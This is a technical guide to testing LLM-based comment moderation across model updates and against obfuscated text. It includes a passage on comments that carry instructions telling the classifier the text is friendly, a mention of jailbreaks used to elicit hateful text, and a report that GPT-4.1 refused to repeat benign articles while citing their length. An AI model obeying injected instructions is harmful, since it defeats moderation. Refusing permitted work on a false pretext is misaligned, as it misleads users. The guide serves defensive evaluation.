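| gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

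Ten pairs of models, four prompts and two sets of texts give 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than five percentage points in 33 of those. The 58.8% is not the chance that a future update will reduce accuracy, because the comparisons overlap, with each model appearing in four pairs. Also, text-davinci-003 was so accurate on the news comments that accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons starting from it there. The models are also several generations old.

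An operator who used the detailed prompt with text-davinci-003 and moved to its official replacement would have gone from 62 errors per 1,000 comments to 267. Only 41 per 1,000 comments were toxic, so at least 226 of the 267 errors were false alarms. A program that flagged nothing would have been right on 95.9% of these comments, more often than any combination in the table.

The best prompt changed as well. On the news comments, the detailed prompt worked best with the first four models, but the prompt with two examples was 8.7 points more accurate with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Even the silent update of gpt-3.5-turbo between March and June 2023 affected the prompts differently, lowering accuracy by 9.6 points with the short instruction placed first and raising it by 4.1 points with the two examples.

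The effect of changing versions also depended on the texts. From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on the news comments and fell by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions. A provider's announcement that a new version does better on some benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will classify comments on a particular forum.

### Verdicts that become wrong

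A regression is a change from a correct verdict to a wrong one after an update. In Ma and colleagues' comparisons, 10.9% of all verdicts regressed. Regressions were common even when an update improved overall accuracy. With the detailed prompt, updating from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the news comments by 7.7 percentage points, but 1.8% of the previously correct verdicts, or about 15 comments, became wrong.

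It would be convenient if regressions happened only to comments the model was already unsure about, since the operator could then recheck just those. To test this, the team ran each text 20 times with a temperature of 0.7, which lets the answers vary, and calculated the entropy of the answers:

entropy = −[p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the share of runs that answered "toxic". Twenty identical answers give an entropy of 0, a split of 15 to 5 gives 0.56, and an even split gives 0.69. Texts that regressed did have a higher average entropy than texts whose verdict stayed the same, 0.171 against 0.051 on the news comments. But in 63.8% of regressions all 20 answers had been identical, so a recheck limited to texts with mixed answers would have missed nearly two thirds of them.

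A model that gives the other answer 5% of the time will still answer identically 20 times in a row in about 36% of cases, so 20 identical answers do not prove that the model will always classify a text the same way. They do show that its answers are far from evenly split, and random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain most of these regressions.

The regressions were also unevenly distributed. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub set but 90% of its regressions, so the updates mostly made the models miss toxic discussions they had caught before. On the news comments, the largest losses came from false alarms. Discussions that attacked someone's code made up 21.6% of the toxic GitHub discussions and 33.3% of the regressions among them. There were only 16 such discussions, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on more texts.

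Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt regression testing, the practice of rerunning old tests after every change to a program. In ordinary software a single failed test usually means a bug, but updating an LLM almost always changes some verdicts, so a test that required every verdict to stay the same would fail at nearly every update. They propose testing slices instead, and rejecting an update only if a slice's error rate rises by more than a preset limit.

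### GPT-4o in May and August 2024

Two releases of a model only three months apart can differ noticeably. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o on comments from 15 Reddit forums. Human moderators had removed half of the comments. The prompt contained the comment, the one before it and the forum's rules. Recall in the table is the share of removed comments that the model caught.

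| | May 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 55.7% | 44.7% |
| Precision | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy | 67.7% | 65.8% |

The August release missed 2,166 comments that the May release had caught. The test set contained about 15,000 removed comments, so the fall in recall means a net loss of roughly 1,650. The August release must also have caught around 500 comments that the May release had missed.

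The update worked much like a higher threshold. The precision and recall figures imply that the false-alarm rate fell from about 20% to about 14%. On a forum where 5% of comments break the rules, the same switch would have raised the miss rate by 11 points but improved accuracy from about 79% to 84%, because most comments are acceptable and the new version flagged fewer of them by mistake. An operator who checked only accuracy on real traffic would have approved the update without noticing the extra misses.

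The reference labels are moderators' decisions from 2016 and 2017, which cover every kind of rule-breaking and include some oversights. These limitations affect both releases equally, so they explain little of the difference between them. The team reports no repeated runs of either release, so a small part of the 2,166 may be ordinary variation in how a model answers identical requests.

### Monitoring hosted models in 2025

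Two known snapshots are simple to compare, but detecting a silent update requires sending the same texts repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that does this with fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia articles. It sends the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week, and every two weeks it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each article word for word.

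The endpoint's flags are moderation verdicts. Between July and September 2025, it flagged 2.4% of the articles, 81.5% of those for violence. These included articles on police dramas and a biography describing a fatal car accident. Dai and colleagues report that the endpoint's flag rate stayed constant between publicly released versions, but 92 articles received different verdicts on different dates, possibly because the data include results from an older version.

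When asked to repeat articles, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of them and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. In 69.8% of its refusals, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text, although it repeated hundreds of longer articles. These percentages show how a hosted model's behaviour can shift without an announcement, but they are not error rates for toxicity classification, because nobody asked the models whether the articles were harmful.

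GPT-4.1's refusals of articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. Each topic has only about ten articles, so a few pages account for the change. The team examined another jump, in refusals of articles about abortion, by repeating the request 100 times for each of several articles. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and never refused an unrelated control article. It refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that article in regular monitoring. At that rate, a single check has a one in four chance of missing the problem.

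A general model prompted to classify comments may return a refusal instead of a verdict. A silent update could make refusals more common for certain topics, leaving more comments on those topics without a verdict. The operator should therefore track the number of refusals by topic as well as the number of flags.

### Classifiers built on another model's internal numbers

Some operators train a small classifier on an LLM's embeddings instead of asking the LLM for a verdict. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers with which the model represents a text internally. This method takes little compute, but two separately trained models need not represent toxicity with the same numbers. If the operator replaces the LLM and keeps the small classifier, the classifier may apply its learned weights to numbers that now mean something else.

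Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem. They trained classifiers on embeddings of news comments from two small Qwen models, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. They measured the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than an acceptable one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. With the noise, this chance fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of the errors.

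The study doesn't show that ordinary updates have this effect, because it never replaced one model with a newer one. The simulated shift was also much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about 1 degree, but they add that noise to each of 896 numbers separately. The total length of the noise is then

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

compared with 1 for the embedding itself, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The team reports a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. That result is hard to explain, because a fixed vector moves every comment's score by nearly the same amount and should leave their order almost unchanged.

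According to the paper, the size of the shift in real updates is unknown, but the precaution it recommends takes little work. The operator already has labelled texts, so after changing the underlying model it can compute new embeddings and retrain the small classifier in one step. The simulation also illustrates why average confidence is a poor warning sign, since a classifier can lose nearly all its accuracy while its confidence stays fairly high.

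### When the texts change

A classifier's error rates can also change without a change of model if people start posting different texts. LLMs now write some of those texts, and newer LLMs write differently from older ones. HateBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested hate speech detectors on LLM-written text. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models. The researchers asked nine LLMs for hateful, neutral and positive statements about 34 groups, both directly and with two jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

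GPT-4 wrote 312 hateful texts for the original benchmark but none this time. GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI models that the team added, also wrote none, but Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 1,253. A test set of hateful texts from older OpenAI models may therefore no longer resemble the hate speech that people generate with LLMs and post.

The same classifier can be much less accurate on one model's writing than on another's. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their new texts and first checked it against the human labels from the original benchmark. Its labels differed from the human labels on 6.2% of the texts from GPT-3.5, 16.7% of those from GPT-4 and 28.9% of those from OPT, an older model from Meta. Most of its errors were acceptable texts that it labelled hateful.

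The choice of labeller also limits what we can conclude from the two sets of counts. OPT produced 310 hateful texts in the original study and 742 in the repeat, although both teams used the same version. The difference must come from something other than the version, such as the switch from human labels to GPT-5-mini's. GPT-4's fall to zero hateful texts is more convincing, because GPT-5-mini tends to label too many texts hateful.

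Becker and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare two versions of OpenAI's moderation model. They found omni-moderation slightly more robust than the older text-moderation against texts altered to evade detection.

An operator needs two kinds of test texts to distinguish changes in the model or prompt from changes in the inputs. On a fixed set of texts, any change in verdicts beyond the noise floor comes from the model or the prompt. A fresh sample of current traffic, drawn and labelled every few months, shows whether the classifier still works on what people are posting.

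### Counting changes in both directions

To compare two versions, the operator should run both on the same labelled texts and count the verdicts that changed. Suppose a test with 2,000 comments gives these results.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,610 | 90 | 1,700 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 190 | 300 |
| Total | 1,720 | 280 | 2,000 |

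Accuracy rises from 85% to 86%. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, checks whether a gain like this could be chance. It ignores the 1,800 comments on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because these reveal nothing about which version is better. If the two versions were equally accurate, each remaining comment would be as likely to be an improvement as a regression, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

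(improvements − regressions)² / (improvements + regressions) = (110 − 90)² / 200 = 2.0

If two versions are equally accurate, the statistic exceeds the usual cut-off of 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It reaches 2.0 about 16% of the time, so this test provides little evidence that the new version is more accurate. With 25 improvements and 5 regressions, the gain would still be one point, but the statistic would be a convincing 13.3.

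Failing to reach the cut-off doesn't mean that the versions are equally good either. The margin of error for the change in accuracy is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(improvements + regressions) / n

where n is the number of comments in the test. Here it is about 1.4 points, so the update could plausibly have done anything from reducing accuracy by 0.4 points to raising it by 2.4. If a tenth of all verdicts change, an operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point needs about 7,800 labelled comments.

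In the test, 90 verdicts that were right before the update are now wrong. If the test resembles real traffic, a forum with 100,000 comments a day would get 4,500 newly wrong verdicts daily, along with 5,500 newly right ones. At the 2.4% noise floor from Haiku's repeated run, about 48 of the 200 flips in the test could have happened without the update.

The overall test can also miss a serious change. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 comments are toxic, all 90 regressions are toxic comments that now pass, and all 110 improvements are acceptable comments that are no longer flagged. The miss rate then rises by 22.5 percentage points and the false-alarm rate falls by 6.9, but the overall statistic stays at 2.0, compared with 90 for the toxic comments alone. The operator should run the test separately on toxic and acceptable comments, especially since GPT-4o's August release changed in the same direction.

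### An update procedure

The operator starts by calling a dated snapshot wherever the provider offers one. With every stored verdict, the operator should record the snapshot name, prompt version, threshold and date. The old version's scores on the whole test set should also be saved, because nobody can produce them again once the provider retires that version.

If the provider offers no snapshot, the operator can detect silent updates by regularly rescoring a control set, which is a fixed collection of texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks that rely on Perspective, and it works for forums too. If the control set has 500 texts and the noise floor is 2.4%, each run should differ from the first on about 12 texts, and more than about 22 differences probably mean that something has changed. The set should include both easy and borderline texts, since most of the regressions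 in Ma and colleagues' study affected texts on which the old model had been consistent.

When a new version appears, the operator runs it on the full test set with the current prompt and counts improvements and regressions, overall and in each slice. Writing down the limits beforehand, for example that no slice's false-alarm rate may rise by more than two percentage points, makes it harder to explain away a bad result when a deadline is close. The limits need to allow for chance variation in small slices, or the operator will reject good updates.

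The next step is to run the alternative prompts on the new version, including those that did worse last time, because the best prompt may have changed, as it did with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The operator should then measure the prompt that does best on the held-out part of the test set.

The operator also has to reset the threshold, as after a change of classifier. A simple starting point is the threshold at which the new version flags as many comments as the old one did. If the error rates still differ at that threshold, the two versions differ in how they rank comments, not just in how strict they are. The operator can then choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error. Any rule that uses the model's confidence also needs refitting.

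Before the switch, the new version should run in parallel on live comments for a week or two, while the old version still makes the decisions. This tests it on current traffic and requires few labels, because people only have to label comments on which the versions disagree. Suppose the two versions disagree on 5,000 of 100,000 comments. People label a random 400 of those without seeing which version gave which verdict, and they side with the new version on 220, or 55%. The estimated gain in accuracy is

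(0.55 − 0.45) × 5% = 0.5 percentage points

with a margin of about 0.5 points. In the earlier example, 2,000 labels from a general sample gave a margin of 1.4 points. The shortcut can't find errors that both versions make, so the operator still needs the ordinary test set to measure the error rates themselves.

Finally, the operator needs to be able to revert to the old snapshot, prompt and threshold together, because restoring only one of them creates a combination that nobody has tested. Switching gradually, starting with perhaps 5% of comments, limits the damage from problems that the tests missed. Both the gradual switch and the option to revert require the old snapshot to still be available, so an operator who begins testing in the last week before its retirement will be unable to revert.

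Operators leaving Perspective can still score their own test comments with it until the service closes, and keep the results for comparison. Hartmann and colleagues have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which can serve as a fixed reference after the closure. These scores show how a new tool differs from Perspective, but close agreement should not be the goal because Perspective itself made serious errors.

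### Self-hosted and hosted models

Zhan and colleagues recommend open models for moderation because a downloaded model changes only when the moderators choose to update it. The team trained small models separately for each Reddit forum. The best, based on Mistral NeMo, had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o's August release, and a recall of 77.7%, compared with 44.7%. Hosted models such as GPT-4o had higher precision, with a gap of about 8 points between the best of each kind.

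Much of that lead probably comes from training on each forum's own moderation decisions, which the hosted models did not have. The team used 8,000 labelled comments per forum, half of them removed by moderators, and many forums have no such archive. GPT-4o is also well behind current hosted models. The results show that a small model can work well on a forum with enough past decisions, but not how it would compare with the best hosted models of late 2026.

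A fixed model also becomes outdated as new insults and events appear, and its errors stay the same until the operator retrains it or adds an explanation to the prompt. The operator also has to pay for hardware and maintenance. Even with the same weights, verdicts can change if the operator moves to different hardware or stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, so those changes need the same tests as a new version.

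Fixed weights are the better choice for researchers who track toxicity over several years, because they can rescore old and new comments with the same model at any time. A forum's choice depends more on its staff and its archive of past moderation decisions. A forum without anyone to run a model can use a hosted snapshot safely enough if it keeps a labelled test set ready and tests the replacement before the provider retires each snapshot.

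An operator that relies on a hosted model can also run a small fixed model on a sample of the same live comments. If the share of flagged comments rises with both models, the comments have probably changed. If it rises only with the hosted model, the operator should suspect an update and rescore the control set.

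## Testing with deliberately obfuscated text

People who want to post banned content on a forum can obfuscate it, altering the text so that people can still read it but a classifier may not. Ordinary test sets contain few obfuscated texts, so the operator has to make them from texts with known reference labels. Some of the texts should be harmless, because many people write oddly for innocent reasons.

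### Why a small change in spelling matters

A person can still recognise "doctor" in "d0ctor", but an LLM receives text only as tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, and if one letter changes, the tokenizer has to build the word from other pieces. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is one token, and the typo "asssembly", which becomes "ass" and "sembly". Because "sembly" is rare, a model may have learned little about it. "Ass" is a mild insult that the writer never intended, so altered spelling could in principle cause false alarms as well as misses.

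*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that, at the same rate of damage, replacing characters changed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. Models also differed more in how they handled replaced characters than deleted words, partly because their tokenizers split the damaged words differently. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. The study used random damage and did not test toxicity, but deliberate obfuscation disrupts tokens in the same way. *TokSuite* (2025) found that models whose tokens are mostly whole words tend to handle typos such as "doctro" worse than models that use smaller pieces.

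Unfamiliar tokens are only part of the explanation. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on correctly spelled text split into single characters. Models that had only learned to predict text produced incoherent continuations, while models further trained to follow instructions could handle the text. However, *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that LLMs generally did better when no word in the input was split.

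### Kinds of disguise

| Kind | Mild example | Why a classifier may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters or spacing | "s1lly" | The tokens are unfamiliar |
| Sound-alike spelling | "loozer" | The reader sounds the word out, and the model can't |
| Emoji | A clown face in place of "fool" | The meaning depends on current usage |
| Coded terms | "The tourists" for a rival team's fans | Every word is ordinary, and only insiders know the meaning |
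| Hostility without hostile words | "How brave of you to post that" | The insult has to be inferred |
| Instructions to the classifier | A comment that ends by telling the moderator it is friendly | The model may obey the comment instead of judging it |

Coded terms and implied insults leave the spelling intact, so cleaning up characters can't help detect them. Detection requires the meaning of the term, perhaps from a glossary in the prompt, or the context of the remark.

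Comments that contain instructions to the classifier are a different problem. These instructions can work because an LLM receives the policy and the comment as one text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of LLMs that judge whether chatbots' answers are harmful, cites research in which attacks caused judges to pass every harmful answer. Operators can mark where the comment starts and ends and tell the model to treat the comment only as data, but they should test whether this works.

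### Disguised Korean text

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, built the KOTOX dataset from pairs of Korean sentences, one neutral and one toxic. Language experts reviewed 7,555 existing pairs and kept 2,294. They also studied disguised text on travel and map sites and wrote rules for five kinds of change: altering sounds, using look-alike characters, switching scripts, rearranging syllables or spaces, and adding symbols or emoji. A program applied two, three or four of these kinds of change to both sentences in each pair, producing 6,882 disguised pairs.

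The dataset supports three tasks: classifying a disguised text as toxic or not, restoring a disguised neutral sentence to its original form, and rewriting a disguised toxic sentence as a readable neutral one. The table gives F1 on the first task for XLM-R, a small multilingual classifier that already had some training on toxicity.

| Further training | Original text | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|
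| None | 79.3% | 56.8% |
| Original Korean text | 95.1% | 53.7% |
| Disguised Korean text | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| Both | 96.2% | 88.1% |

Training on ordinary Korean made the classifier much better at ordinary Korean and slightly worse at disguised Korean. Its 53.7% on disguised Korean is probably close to guessing, since random guessing scores 50% if F1 is averaged over both classes. Two classifiers built for English scored between 33% and 37% without further training. With the same averaging, a program that gave every text the same verdict would score about as much.

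People could still read the disguised sentences. Three native speakers restored 500 of them, and their versions scored 82 out of 100 for overlap with the originals. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36 after training on KOTOX, and GPT-4.1 scored 53 with five examples in its prompt.

### Current LLMs and disguised Chinese

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., September 2026), the most recent broad study, tested 12 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 980 Chinese texts. Some versions of the texts replaced characters with their visible parts, and others used look-alike symbols from other scripts. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified the originals 99% of the time.

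Obfuscation raised the miss rate by an average of 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. Disguising the whole text raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. Altering only the words that decided the verdict, or only the words around them, raised the false-alarm rate by about 5 points in each case. Odd-looking characters can therefore make a model flag harmless text even when the important words are intact.

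The models kept only 75.7% of the verdicts they got right on the clean text. About 12% of all verdicts went from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy fell by just 5 points. The team reports no repeated runs, so some of these flips are probably noise. Some flips only swapped the two harmful labels, "hostile" and "abusive", which wouldn't change whether a forum flags the text.

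The models chose the correct label out of four for only about half of the clean texts, and two annotators initially agreed on those labels with a kappa of just 0.33. The changes caused by obfuscation are therefore more informative than the accuracy figures. The next table shows, for five of the models, what share of the texts they had labeled correctly were still labeled correctly when the whole text was obfuscated.

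| Model | Characters split into parts | Look-alike symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |

Each figure is based on only about 100 texts, so the margin of error is as high as about 10 points, but the gap between the best and worst models is much larger. No comparable results appear to be public for GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, or for emoji and English disguises on models of this generation. Operators who use one of these models have to run the test themselves.

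### Harmless text that looks odd

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) built a small guard model for Russian and English. They tested it on 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests to chatbots, each in its original form and in eight altered forms. Across the altered forms, the false-alarm rate was 13.9% and the miss rate 12.3%. The table shows five of the altered forms.

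| Form of the request | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Typed with the wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewrite | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Writing in capitals, which barely disguises text, more than tripled the false-alarm rate. Many people also write Russian in Latin letters because they don't have a Cyrillic keyboard. The developers measured these rates on their own test set, which they also used while improving the model, so the rates may be optimistic.

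A test needs harmless texts as well as harmful ones, because a model that simply flags more altered text would otherwise seem to have become better at detecting harm. Llama Guard 4, another guard model, missed 38% of the harmful requests in their original form and only 16% in altered form, but it also flagged 24% of the altered harmless requests, compared with 7% of unaltered ones. The model seems to treat odd writing as a sign of harm, although the true increase may differ because the unaltered harmless set included many other requests.

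### Metamorphic testing and the commercial services

Metamorphic testing tests software without knowing the correct output for every input. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Wang (2024), in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied this to moderation with a tool called MTTM. It changes the characters, words or structure of a toxic sentence while preserving the meaning, and the moderation software should still classify the sentence as toxic. A program can generate many tests this way from one labelled sentence. MTTM found failures in commercial moderation software, and its test cases helped to improve the software.

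The rule that a toxic sentence must keep its label when obfuscated doesn't test harmless sentences, so a classifier that flagged everything unusual would pass. A forum operator should also check that harmless sentences are still labeled harmless after obfuscation. The operator still has to measure the miss rate, because a classifier may miss both the original and the obfuscated version of a toxic sentence.

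The method also requires that the change preserve the meaning, which is harder to ensure for rewording than for spelling. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) audited services from OpenAI, Perspective, Google Cloud and Clarifai using two natural changes: translating one sentence of a comment into German and back, or having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the comment. Translation changed few verdicts, but paraphrasing turned most of the unsafe verdicts on Reddit comments into safe ones for every service except Google's. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's endpoint flagged only 35% of the comments it had flagged before.

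The two researchers then read 100 paraphrases of harmful Reddit comments and judged that 16 had become harmless. If that share is typical, OpenAI's endpoint was right to drop about 16 of every 65 flags it dropped, and the other 49 or so were new misses. Even 49 may be too high, because a chat model can soften a comment enough to bring it below the threshold without making it harmless. OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested, and Perspective is closing, so the audit is more useful for its method than as a guide to today's services.

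### Normalizing or restoring the text

Normalization means converting unusual characters to standard ones before classification. A program can replace look-alike letters, delete invisible characters and shorten long runs of the same letter. Normalization takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but none of these studies measured how much it improves an LLM's toxicity classifications.

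Normalization can also damage ordinary writing. The Russian word "сор" (litter) looks like the English word "cop", and a program that converts every look-alike letter will turn it into "cop". Removing accents turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), and shortening every double letter turns "good" into "god". Deleting invisible characters damages Persian text, which uses one to separate parts of words. A safer rule converts look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, although people also mix alphabets for fun or in brand names.

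The operator can instead ask an LLM to restore the intended text first. This can handle sound-alike spelling and rearranged letters, but the KOTOX scores show how often restoration fails. The trained Qwen model's overlap score dropped from 36 to 22 on 144 real disguised reviews. Lee and colleagues did not test whether classifying the restored text improves the verdicts.

The Chinese results suggest that restoring the original text leaves much of the problem unsolved. Wang and colleagues had every model write out the text it saw and the message it thought the writer intended before giving a verdict, so the losses described above occurred despite that step. They did not test the models without it, so its benefit is unknown. Warning the models that the text might be disguised raised the share of correct verdicts they kept by only 1.0 to 1.4 points for typed text. GPT-5.5 gained more on texts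 full of look-alike symbols, rising from 66.7% to 76.8%. Showing the models a picture of the text seemed to help with look-alikes but to hurt when characters were split into parts.

A model that restores obfuscated text may also "correct" dialect spelling, and the earlier dialect tests showed that this kind of rewriting can change a verdict. It might also turn a playful invented word into an insult. Neither study measured these errors. The operator should keep the original next to the restored version and review the cases where only the restored version is flagged.

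### Retraining and suppressing attention heads

An operator who has the model's weights can change the model itself. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) compared three ways to do this. They used the classifiers' internal calculations to find small word substitutions that changed their verdicts, such as replacing "observations" with "terms". The table shows accuracy for RoBERTa, a small classifier, on two datasets. The original model's accuracy on the altered texts is zero by design, because they are all texts that had fooled it.

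| Defence | Jigsaw, clean | Jigsaw, altered | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Training on altered texts as well | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |
| Training with disturbed internal numbers | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
| Suppressing two attention heads | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |

Training on altered texts improved results on altered text in both datasets. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 10.9 points for Jigsaw's comments, while results on unaltered text improved for KOTOX. Both sets of training data included harmless altered texts. Without them, a model could learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity.

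Retraining works best on disguises that resemble the training examples. An earlier version of the Russian guard model missed 35.7% of texts typed with the wrong keyboard layout when its training data included such texts, and 62.6% when it didn't. Oblakov and colleagues added training data in six rounds, and the model repeatedly caught more disguised harmful requests but raised more false alarms on disguised harmless ones, or raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful requests. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues report results for dialect.

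Switching off attention heads requires no retraining. An attention head is a small part of a model that controls how information from some tokens affects the processing of others. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off each head in turn to find the ones that contributed most to the errors on altered texts. Switching off two of them looks like the best defence on Jigsaw and loses only 0.6 points on clean text.

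That small loss hides a large increase in misses. The clean test comments were only 7.9% toxic. When the researchers varied that share, the loss of accuracy rose from 1.67 points with 10% toxic comments to 36.88 points with 90%. If m is the rise in the miss rate and f the rise in the false-alarm rate, then

0.1 × m + 0.9 × f = 1.67 and 0.9 × m + 0.1 × f = 36.88

which gives m ≈ 41 and f ≈ −3. The classifier missed about 41 points more of the toxic comments, without any disguise, in exchange for slightly fewer false alarms.

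The gain on altered comments is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers attacked 7,400 comments and fooled RoBERTa on 2,415. Only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the 2,415 (76%) must have been harmless comments that RoBERTa wrongly flagged. A program that flagged nothing would get all of these right and do about as well as the defence, so suppression may work mainly by making the classifier flag fewer comments.

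Llama Guard 2 is closer to the classifiers most operators would use. Switching off one of its heads restored 37.3% of the verdicts that alterations to ToxiGen texts had changed, but the researchers did not measure whether this made the classifier less accurate on clean text. Before adopting this defence, an operator would need to measure misses and false alarms separately on clean comments, including comments in dialect and in other scripts.

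### Combining classifiers

Two classifiers together can catch more toxic comments than one if they make different errors. Suppose each misses 30% of disguised toxic comments and flags 13% of disguised harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging a comment when either classifier flags it lowers the miss rate to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% but raises the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.87² ≈ 24%. Requiring both to agree lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.7% but raises the miss rate to 51%.

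Real classifiers share many errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on chatbots' answers to harmful requests. Attackers had altered most of the requests to get past the chatbots' safeguards. On 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, the judges performed only slightly better than chance. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% when the other three were all wrong, whereas it would have stayed near 54% if their errors had been independent. The judges' average scores did not clearly agree with the human ratings.

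The "coin flip" result doesn't apply to moderation in general. People labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. The texts were chatbots' answers, not disguised comments. The study shows that judges can be poor at checking one another's flags, and that their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Combining models of different types may work better. Substitutions designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa fooled Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time, although attacks designed for Llama Guard 2 itself succeeded 80.5% of the time. Models that split words differently may also fail on different misspellings, but none of these studies tested such a pair on disguised toxicity.

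### People who adapt

A fixed test set measures how often particular disguises work, but a person whose comment gets blocked can try another one. If each new disguise has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Real attempts to evade a classifier are not independent, and most people give up sooner. But once someone finds a way of obfuscating text that works, others can copy it, so the type of obfuscation a classifier handles worst matters more than its average performance.

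At one stage in the Russian guard model's development, the training and test versions of the wrong-keyboard disguise handled a few letters differently, and the model missed 67.5% of the harmful requests disguised this way. After the developers matched the two versions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. Both changes may have contributed, but the small mismatch probably made the model miss many more requests, so a good result on one version of a disguise may not hold for a slightly different one.

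Published defences are rarely tested against new attacks. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested theirs on texts altered to fool the original model, but did not look for new substitutions that would fool the defended one. An operator can get a more realistic result by reserving one kind of disguise for testing and keeping it out of training and prompt development. It also helps to have someone who did not build the defence write new disguises, with a fixed number of attempts per comment, and to report how many comments get through. The operator should regularly add new examples from the forum to the test set and keep the set private.

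### A test with matched pairs

The operator takes toxic and harmless comments from the labelled test set and disguises a copy of each, using the same kinds of change for both groups. Two people who haven't seen the originals write down what each disguised comment says, and the operator drops any pair whose disguised comment they can't read correctly. The classifier then labels both versions in the same run, in shuffled order. Suppose 400 toxic and 400 harmless pairs give these results.

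| | Both versions flagged | Only clean flagged | Only disguised flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 250 | 70 (lost detections) | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless | 14 | 6 | 38 (new false alarms) | 342 |

Disguising the comments raises the miss rate from 20% to 32.5% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 13%, although the total number of flags barely changes, from 340 on the clean comments to 322 on the disguised ones. The increases are 12.5 ± 4.7 and 8.0 ± 3.3 points, using the same margin for paired results as for model updates earlier. A second run on the clean versions shows how much the results vary when the text stays the same, and a separate table for each kind of disguise shows which ones work best.

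Some harmless writing has no clean version to compare with, such as dialect, comments in other scripts, usernames, all-capital posts and playful spellings like "sooo gooood". Each type needs its own slice of the test data, and people who know the dialect or language need to check the labels. The operator then measures the false-alarm rate on each slice with and without the defence.

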